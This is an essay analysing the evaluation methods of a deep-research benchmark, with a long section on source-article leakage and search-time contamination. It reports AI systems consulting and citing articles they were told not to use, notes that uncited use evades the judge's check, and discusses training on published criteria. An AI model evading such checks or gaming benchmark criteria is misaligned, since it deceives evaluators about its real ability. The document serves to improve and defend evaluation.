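The choice to use published articles as the standard deserves some trust. Few test makers could afford to commission 132 articles that each take experts weeks or months to write. The authors wrote for readers in their field, so they had no reason to favour any system, and other specialists could object during peer review and after publication.

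A reader who doubts a criterion can also check the passage behind it, and could catch the wrong city in the van Mensch sample this way. Readers can't do this when an expert writes a criterion without a source text, as in ResearchRubrics. But the passage only shows that the criterion came from the article, not that another expert would have required the same fact.

### The claimed gap between systems and experts

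The best system in the first results met fewer than half of the criteria, and Li and colleagues conclude that a "substantial gap" separates deep-research systems from human experts. This conclusion is weak because no expert has been scored for comparison. Some newer systems have passed 50%, but the same weakness applies at any score.

The source article can't fill this role because the automatic 90% check almost guarantees it a high score. An author who marked a colleague's essay against a list of points from their own essay would also find a gap.

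Li and colleagues do not report how a second expert would score on the same task without seeing the article. OpenAI's o3 system scored 45.4%. If second experts averaged 85%, o3 would reach only about half of their level. If they averaged 60%, it would reach three quarters, and if they averaged 45%, there would be no gap. Li and colleagues concede that even experts' reports are "unlikely to satisfy all reviewers in a single pass", which is a good reason not to treat 100% as the human level.

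### Two reviews of T-cell exhaustion

A thought experiment can use two articles from Li and colleagues' source list, numbers 63 and 64. Both review T-cell exhaustion, the decline of immune cells during a long infection or cancer. *Mitochondrial Metabolism in T-Cell Exhaustion* (number 63; Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food. Its first author is not the Li behind the benchmark. *The current state and future of T-cell exhaustion research* (number 64; Jenkins, Whitehead and colleagues, 2023) covers how to define exhausted cells and produce them in the laboratory, with one short section on metabolism.

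Suppose a task based on the 2025 review asks how mitochondria change in exhausted T cells and how doctors might reverse the damage. Now submit the 2023 review as if a system had written it. These six criteria are invented, but each uses a statement from the 2025 review:

| The report must state that | Mark for the 2023 review | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the protein PGC-1α reduces the production of mitochondria | 1 | It gives the same cause |
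| Reactive oxygen compounds from faulty mitochondria prolong the cell's activation | 1 | It describes this effect |
| Terminally exhausted cells rely mainly on glycolysis, a way of breaking down sugar | 0 | It suggests that exhausted cells rely on fatty acids |
| Mitochondrial dysfunction is a hallmark of exhaustion | 0 | It notes that metabolic changes may be only a side effect |
| The drug axitinib relieves a lack of oxygen | 0 | It does not mention the drug |
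| Stromal cells can pass mitochondria to T cells through tiny tubes | 0 | The main study appeared in 2024 |

The example matters because the 2023 review's four failures have different causes. Two come from scientific disagreement, one from the review's scope and one from its date, and none of them shows that Jenkins and colleagues did poor work. The score of two out of six is not an estimate of how the review would do on a full list. The axitinib criterion is close to a real one, since Li and colleagues probably took their own axitinib example from the 2025 review, which recommends the drug for the same purpose.

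Even the disagreement about energy may be smaller than it looks. Li, Feng and colleagues say that cells use fatty acids at an earlier stage of exhaustion and rely on glycolysis only when terminally exhausted. Jenkins and colleagues mention fatty acids without specifying a stage. A reader could accept both accounts, but only one can earn credit under a yes-or-no criterion.

The two reviews also have only ten references in common, out of 141 in the 2025 review and 162 in the 2023 review. If the 2023 review were the standard instead, the 2025 review would probably score just as badly, because it has almost nothing on producing exhausted cells in the laboratory, which takes up much of the 2023 review.

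These two articles therefore can't provide the missing score. A fair test would give a second immunologist the same task and time limit as the systems, with several weeks to work and no access to the source article. The same judge model would then mark the result, and researchers would repeat the test across many tasks.

If other experts scored around 85%, that would suggest that specialists working separately choose much the same facts and conclusions. One article would then fairly represent expert opinion, and the systems' lower scores would show a real shortfall. The main caution is that a specialist may have read the source article years earlier and remember it.

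A score of around 45% would be harder to interpret. Many of the criteria might reflect one author's selection, the task might have been unclear, or the second expert might have done a poor job. Other specialists would have to read both articles to decide which of these explanations apply. A system that also scored 45% wouldn't necessarily be as good as the expert, who may have left out a detail on purpose where the system failed to find it. The test could still rank systems, since the same criteria apply to all of them, but it couldn't show how far they are from expert level.

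Separate scores for recall and analysis would show whether second experts reach the same conclusions from different facts. If they scored low on recall but high on analysis, that would be a strong argument against letting recall make up three quarters of the total.

### How much the choice of report matters

The closest available evidence comes from finance, where Wang and colleagues used RubricAtlas to measure how much a single expert report leaves out. The 3,079 reports in RubricAtlas came from 64 institutions between January and September 2026. A language model broke each report down into the questions it addressed and its conclusions. Each of the 99 types combines an industry with a kind of question.

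Within each type, a model matched questions that reports had worded differently, and a second model checked the matches. Wang and colleagues dropped most questions with fewer than three supporting reports. This left 921 questions, typically supported by 14 reports from nine institutions. For example, 14 of the 21 reports on oil and gas producers, each about a different firm, examine what gives the firm an advantage over its peers and whether that advantage can last.

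One of the researchers, a graduate student in finance, checked 297 matches and judged 78% faithful, 15% partly faithful and 7% wrong.

The typical report covered 54% of the questions, but the average for each type of report ranged from 14% to 83%. Part of this variation reflects what a report is for. Regular reports on a company typically covered 73% of the questions, while reviews of past events covered 33%. Length mattered less, with the longest third of reports covering 63% and the shortest third 50%.

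Wang and colleagues then tested the effect of basing the standard on fewer reports. They drew one, three or ten reports at random for each type, kept only the questions that at least one of them covered, and recalculated the scores of ten research agents. As a control, they kept the same number of questions chosen at random.

| Reports per type | Questions covered | Tau with the full ranking | Tau with random questions |
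|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 79% | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 96% | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The 51% is an average over random draws, so it differs slightly from the median of 54%. Ten reports recover nearly all of the questions and almost the same ranking of agents. Using one report changes the ranking more than using an equally short random list of questions, so the change depends partly on which questions remain, as well as how many.

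Another test is closer to Li and colleagues' method. Each of the 99 tasks came from one report, so Wang and colleagues kept only the questions in that report.

| Questions kept | Average rise in score | Tau with the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Those in the task's own source report | 10.5 points | 0.60 |
| Random, same number | 1.2 points | 0.81 |
| Random, same number and same mix of common and less common questions | 5.6 points | 0.74 |

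Ten agents form 45 pairs, so a tau of 0.60 means about nine pairs changed order. Some of these changes are unimportant, because the agents ranked third to seventh on the full list are within 1.5 points of each other. Resampling the tasks changes the ranking less, with a tau of 0.79.

The controls explain about half of the rise in scores. A source report tends to contain the questions that most analysts ask, and agents do better on those. The other 4.9 points may arise because the task came from the same report, so its wording steers agents towards that report's questions. Scoring against a single source may therefore overstate how well agents perform. Alternatively, the full list may include questions that don't suit the task, which would make the single source the better standard. Wang and colleagues didn't distinguish between these explanations.

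If the same pattern held for Li and colleagues' test, a wider standard would lower the systems' scores. But it may not hold, because RubricAtlas checks which analyses a report contains, not what they conclude. Li and colleagues require particular facts and conclusions, and two experts could differ much more on those.

RubricAtlas covers one field in one language. Its reports of the same type are about different companies or events, so the 54% doesn't show how often two experts agree about the same company or event. Analysts in one market may also share habits and templates, which would make their reports more alike than two immunology reviews.

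Wang and colleagues also used a fixed list of criteria rather than writing a new one from each report. A list written from a single report would include questions that only that report raises, and they had already removed most of those. Relying on one report could therefore have a larger effect than it appears from their figures.

Their results still support pooling. When they removed each task's source report from the pool, only 14 of 912 questions lost enough support to drop out. No agent's average score changed by more than 0.27 points, and tau was 0.96.

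### Weighting facts by agreement

Researchers who evaluated automatic summaries faced the same problem, and in 2004 Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau published the Pyramid method to address it. Several people summarize the same documents, and annotators list the separate facts in their summaries. Each fact's weight is the number of summaries that include it. Most facts appear in only one or two summaries and a few appear in all of them, which gives the pyramid its shape.

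Suppose four experts each write a short answer to the small-cities question, and two systems each report two of the experts' facts:

| Fact | Experts who include it | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the people leaving are graduates | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Yes | No |
| Pay for the same job is lower | 2, 3, 4 | Yes | No |
| Few vacancies suit graduates | 1, 3 | No | No |
| A local college closed | 1 | No | Yes |
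| A large employer moved away | 2 | No | Yes |

Expert 1's answer contains three facts, and each system reports one of them, so both score 33% if that answer alone is the standard. Under the Pyramid method, System 1 earns 4 + 3 = 7, the highest possible total for two facts, so it scores 7/7, or 100%. System 2 earns 1 + 1 = 2 and scores 2/7, or 29%.

A very short answer can score 100% under the original formula, because one fact with the top weight is enough. A later version divides by the best possible total for an answer of average length. The experts average 2.75 facts each, or about three, so the best total is 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. System 1 then scores 78% and System 2 scores 22%.

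The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) used a simpler scheme in its 2003 evaluation of question-answering programs. For questions such as who a person was, an assessor listed the relevant facts, called nuggets, and labelled each one "vital" or "okay". Only vital nuggets counted towards recall, but each nugget of either kind in an answer allowed it 100 characters. Text beyond the total allowance lowered the answer's precision.

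If an assessor labels the first two facts in the table vital and the others okay, System 1 has a recall of 100% and System 2 has 0%. With two nuggets, each answer may use 200 characters, so an answer of 400 characters would have a precision of 50%. Such a strict allowance suits a paragraph better than a report of several thousand words, much of which is explanation.

TREC's assessors drew on their own research and on the programs' answers, so their lists of nuggets did not depend on one text. But one person decided which nuggets were vital. In 2006, Jimmy Lin and Dina Demner-Fushman proposed having several assessors label the same nuggets and weighting each nugget by the number who called it vital.

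Li and colleagues could adopt this last idea without finding new articles. If several specialists voted on each existing criterion, a minor paper by van Mensch would probably count for much less than his doctoral thesis. But voting wouldn't add important facts that the article omits. A full Pyramid with four references per task would need 396 more articles, and the two T-cell reviews show how hard it is to find even a pair that answer the same question.

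Weighting a fact by how many experts mention it also has a drawback, because it favours what the field already knows. The 2024 study of mitochondria passing between cells might appear in only the newest of four reviews and get the lowest weight, although its finding could be the one a reader most needs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their own list has the same problem, since a recurring question is not necessarily important.

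### Wikipedia articles as the standard

*Wiki Live Challenge* (2026) replaces the expert's article with one from Wikipedia, which many volunteers may have written together. The paper objects that the reference reports in earlier tests came from strong models or the open web, often without expert evaluation. It selects 100 articles across 15 fields from 304 suitable ones with Wikipedia's "Good Article" status, and bases its scoring on Wikipedia's criteria for that status.

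A Good Article is a reasonable standard for information recall because a reviewer has checked that it is broad in coverage, neutral and based on sources that readers can consult. The reviewer is a volunteer who has not contributed substantially to the article and needs no qualification in its subject, so *Wiki Live Challenge* is too generous when it describes the process as expert review.

A Wikipedia Good Article is a weaker standard for analysis, because Wikipedia forbids original research, including any new conclusion an editor draws by combining sources. The article can report what experts have concluded, but a system that reached a sound conclusion of its own would be doing something the article's writers were not allowed to do.

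*DRBench Pro* also uses Wikipedia but does not rely on one article, on the grounds that a single reference answer rarely contains all the relevant knowledge. Its trees of linked pages supply 44,102 criteria for 144 tasks, covering a much wider range of facts than one article per task could. However, although many people wrote those facts, a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, decided which of them a good report should cover by selecting which links to follow, keeping 50 from each starting page and up to five from every later one.

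## Keeping the source article out of the system's reach

Anyone, including the systems being tested, can read Li and colleagues' source articles online. A system that opens the right article finds nearly every required fact and conclusion in one place, because the criteria came from that article. Its report could score far higher than its research deserved. The open licences make this problem worse because they allow other websites to repost or translate the article.

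### The blocked list and the -1 mark

Li and colleagues use two safeguards against this leakage. First, they list blocked articles in the prompt and instruct the system not to consult them. Second, they give the judge model the source article's title, authors and web addresses during marking. If the sentence that meets a criterion cites the article, the judge model gives -1 instead of 1. For example, if two reports both give 1947 as Peter van Mensch's year of birth, the one that cites a museum's website passes, while the one that cites *A History of Museology* gets -1. A -1 counts as not passed, like a 0, but the marking program also uses it to calculate a leakage rate.

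The first safeguard, an instruction not to use the source article, has to name the article and so reveals where the answers are. Li and colleagues also warn that the instruction may change how well a system performs.

The leakage rate appears to be the share of criteria marked -1. If so, the last column shows what each system would have scored if those criteria had counted as passes.

| System | Leakage rate (%) | Published total | Total with -1 counted as a pass |
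|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 13.20 | 39.25 | 52.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.54 | 41.98 | 46.52 |
| OpenAI o3 | 2.67 | 45.40 | 48.07 |
| Tongyi | 2.32 | 29.89 | 32.21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.90 | 44.60 | 46.50 |
| Doubao | 1.64 | 40.99 | 42.63 |
| Perplexity | 0.85 | 38.58 | 39.43 |
| Grok | 0.24 | 39.23 | 39.47 |

Li and colleagues report an average of 3.64%, which matches the average for the seven systems other than Gemini 3 Pro. The average for all eight is 3.42%, or 2.0% without Qwen3-Max.

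Without the -1 mark, Qwen3-Max would have come first instead of fifth. Its published total may be too low. If it had followed the instruction, it might have found some of the same facts on other pages and passed those criteria legitimately. Its score would then have been between 39 and 52, a range that includes the totals of five other systems.

### What the rates miss

The judge model receives only the finished report, so it can detect leakage only from a citation. A system that reads the article but doesn't cite it loses no marks, which gives developers an incentive to hide the source. The leakage rates also depend partly on how often a system cites its sources. Grok's 0.24% could mean that it rarely opened the articles, or that it opened them but seldom cited them.

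The judge model may also fail to recognize copies of the article, such as a translation or a repost under another name, because it compares citations with the listed title and addresses. In the van Mensch sample, the blocked entry names only the whole book and its editor, so a citation of just Chung's chapter might not be caught. The rule also doesn't cover news stories and later reviews that repeat the article's conclusions, although reading them is a normal part of research.

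In February 2026, Li and colleagues published the tasks and all the criteria, which are even more useful to a system than the source article. A system that found the criteria could copy the required facts from them without penalty, because the -1 rule covers only the source article. The first results date from November 2025, so this affects only later ones.

Search logs would show much more than citations. Wang and colleagues ran the ten agents in their financial test themselves, so they could check every search result and every page the agents opened. The title of the report behind the task appeared in 53 of 980 runs, or 5.4%. Reports from these runs scored 0.7 points below the average for their tasks, with a margin of error of nearly three points, so there was no detectable benefit. This is mildly reassuring, but finding the source would probably help a system more in Li and colleagues'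 test, where the criteria contain the answers.

### Blocking at the search tool

A more reliable method is to remove the article from the search results and block its address, so the system can't read it whatever its instructions are. Li and colleagues recommend this to anyone who can do it, and the public data lists each article's title, authors and addresses so that it can be blocked.

Outsiders can't block the source article in closed products such as ChatGPT or Gemini. They can change the prompt, but the company runs the search tool and doesn't share most of the log. The companies could apply the block and publish the result, but readers would have to trust a developer's account of its own test. An outside evaluator with access to the logs could confirm that the block had worked.

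Even this kind of block needs a list that covers the journal's own page, reposted copies, preprints and the published criteria, and somebody has to update that list as new copies appear.

### Leaked answers in other tests

Other researchers have measured the problem on tests with fixed answers. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named it "search-time contamination", meaning that a search returns the test question together with its answer. They studied three widely used tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. On about 3% of the questions, agents found the test's own data, with the answers, on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets. Accuracy on those questions fell when the researchers blocked the site.

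Blocking one site leaves many others where a system may find the answers. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined full logs from Tongyi's open system on six sets of medical questions. They looked for pages that contained both the question and its answer, including flashcards and exam-preparation sites. The system found such pages for 507 of 2,089 questions (24%) in MedMCQA, a 2022 set drawn from Indian medical entrance exams, but for fewer than 1% in MedXpertQA, released in 2025. The true rates may be higher, since the automatic detector missed about one in six leaks in a sample that people had labelled.

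Finding a leaked answer immediately raised the system's accuracy. In MedMCQA, the system had the right answer at 19% of the steps where it found a leak, and at 79% of the steps that followed. Part of this rise comes from the scoring, which counts a step as wrong if the system hasn't yet given an answer.

The effect on the overall score was smaller. Wang, Zhang and colleagues put it at up to 4% on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This figure seems to come from comparing the system's accuracy on all the questions (24.8%) with its accuracy on those where no search result pointed to a suspicious site (20.8%). The two sets of questions differ, and one may be easier. The system found a leaked answer for only three of the 149 questions, so leaked answers can't have added more than about two points. On MedMCQA, leaving out the 507 affected questions lowers accuracy from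 87.3% to about 84.9%.

The same study includes a smaller check of commercial systems. Gemini's deep-research system visited a page with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams. But it scored 97% without web search and 99% with it, so the leaks could hardly have raised its score. A leakage rate measures how often a system could have copied an answer, but how much copying helps depends on how much the system could have answered anyway. Leaks could raise scores much more on Li and colleagues' test, where the best systems fail about half of the criteria.

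The most relevant result for tests built from articles is that of Valyu, a company whose search tool draws on selected professional sources. Its system found no leaked answers to the MedQA questions, but it found leaked answers to 65 of 100 PubMedQA questions, which come from the abstracts of medical papers (the study's main text gives 78%). Limiting a search to reputable journals therefore doesn't prevent leakage when the test is built from articles in those journals, and most of Li and colleagues' source articles come from such journals.

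### Frozen web collections

An evaluator can save a fixed collection of web pages and let systems search only that, instead of blocking pages on the live web. BrowseComp-Plus does this for questions from BrowseComp, and *DR³-Eval* and part of *DRBench Pro* take a similar approach with longer reports. The evaluator can delete the source article and every known copy before the test begins. All systems search the same pages, which don't change between tests.

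Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, used a simulated search service for all six of their tests, including the first DeepResearch Bench, to make the results reproducible. They also checked that the results were consistent with live search. This check is useful because a saved collection can make the work too easy if it contains only relevant pages, since a system then never has to reject a bad source.

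Frozen collections don't help much with commercial products, which come with their own search tools. They would also take a lot of work to build for Li and colleagues' test. For each of the thousands of recall criteria, the collection would need at least one supporting page other than the source article, which would have to be left out. Some criteria may have no such page.

### Facts that only the article contains

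Blocking the source article can make a criterion impossible to meet if the required fact appears nowhere else. The expert reviewers checked that each required fact was publicly available, but the article is public, so a fact found only there could pass this check.

Figures calculated specifically for the source article are the most likely to cause trouble. For example, to get the pooled estimate from the review of salt substitutes without reading it, a system would have to find the same trials, extract the same results and use the same statistical method. Missing one trial could change the answer. The margin of error for calculated figures helps with rounding but not with a different selection of studies.

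Reviews also contain facts about themselves, such as how many studies they included. About 20 of the listed titles describe a systematic or scoping review, in which researchers search databases and keep the studies that fit their rules. Suppose a criterion requires a report to state that 43 studies met the rules. A team that did equally good work with slightly different rules would get a different number. A system could find the number 43 only in the article, in a copy of it, or on a page that quotes it.

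The reviewers should have removed criteria like this. Li and colleagues do not report the highest score a system could reach without the article, so it is unknown how many remain. If 15% of the criteria were out of reach, the maximum score would be 85%, and OpenAI's o3 system, which scored 45%, would have met 53% of the criteria within reach. The ranking would probably change little, since every system faces the same limit. But the claim that the best system met fewer than half of the requirements would understate its performance.

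People could measure the limit without much difficulty by taking a random sample of criteria and searching for each fact with the article blocked. With 400 criteria, the estimate would be accurate to about five percentage points, although a failed search can't prove that a fact is unavailable. The results would also help to detect leakage. If a report gives a figure that careful searchers could find only in the article, and shows no calculation for it, the system has probably read the article or a copy.

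### Training on articles and criteria

If a model's training data included a source article, the model can repeat the article's findings from memory even when search blocks it, with no citation for the judge model to detect. The published criteria create a more direct risk, because a developer could train a system on them. Li and colleagues discuss the use of their test as training data mainly as a possible infringement of the original authors' rights, but training on the test would also make the scores useless as evidence of research ability.

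The risk is practical because developers already train systems on similar lists of criteria. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a model writes several reports on the same question and a judge model scores each one against the criteria. Training then makes the writing model more likely to produce reports like those that scored above the group's average. Mei and colleagues use the share of yes-or-no criteria a report meets as the reward, and Li and colleagues calculate their total score the same way. A developer could therefore use the 9,430 criteria as a reward with almost no changes.

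Training on other criteria is legitimate and may improve research skills, but it may also teach a system to write text that a judge model scores highly. To tell these effects apart, developers need tests that were not used in training.

In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a system trained this way and the steps they took to keep its tests separate. Like Li and colleagues, they work backwards from evidence. A language model divides a broad topic into smaller questions, retrieves documents for each, and then writes a research task and criteria from the same material. Another model checked the results and usually revised them, leaving 9,064 tasks with an average of seven criteria each. About 58% of the criteria concern facts and the rest reasoning.

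The criteria make up half of the reward, and format, citations and the number of searches make up the other half. A small model, DeepRubric-8B, averaged 60.8 on three tests, including the first DeepResearch Bench, after learning the report format from 200 examples. Training with this reward raised its average to 68.3. DR Tulu-8B, a similar model trained with criteria that changed during training, scored 68.2 but needed about 13 times as much computing time.

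Zhu and colleagues kept training and testing separate. They did not use the tests' questions, criteria or reference material to create training data or calculate rewards. A Qwen model assigned the rewards, while Gemini and GPT models scored the tests. The system searched saved copies of Wikipedia and scientific papers during training, and the live web during the tests. Any improvement is therefore unlikely to come only from learning how one model scores reports or memorizing one set of pages. However, these measures apply only to training, and a system searching the live web could still come across a public test.

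Li and colleagues also tested the criteria on 750 pairs of reports, each an original and a copy with three to five facts changed. The judge model did not rate the original higher in about 6% of pairs when the criteria were written from the retrieved evidence, compared with 13% when they were written from the question and a quick search. This supports their view that criteria based on specific evidence better expose false statements.

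To check the scores without a judge model, Zhu and colleagues compared DeepRubric-8B with DR Tulu-8B on 30 questions. Three people with research experience read each pair of reports, in varying order, without knowing which system wrote which. The majority decided each result.

| Quality | DeepRubric better | Tie | DR Tulu better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| Citations | 11 | 12 | 7 |
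| Overall | 12 | 10 | 8 |

DeepRubric-8B did better on all three, but 30 pairs are too few to establish that it is the better system. If the two systems were equally good, chance would produce an overall split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 about half the time. Even a split at least as uneven as the one for facts and evidence would occur about 13% of the time. Zhu and colleagues reasonably treat the comparison as a check on which system is better, not on how much better it is.

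The comparison also doesn't test whether training on criteria produces reports that people prefer, because both systems were trained that way. To test that, readers would have to compare DeepRubric-8B's reports with those of the same model before reinforcement learning. A developer who trained on criteria and then reported a higher score on Li and colleagues' test would need the same before-and-after comparison, along with evidence that the test's articles and criteria weren't in the training data.
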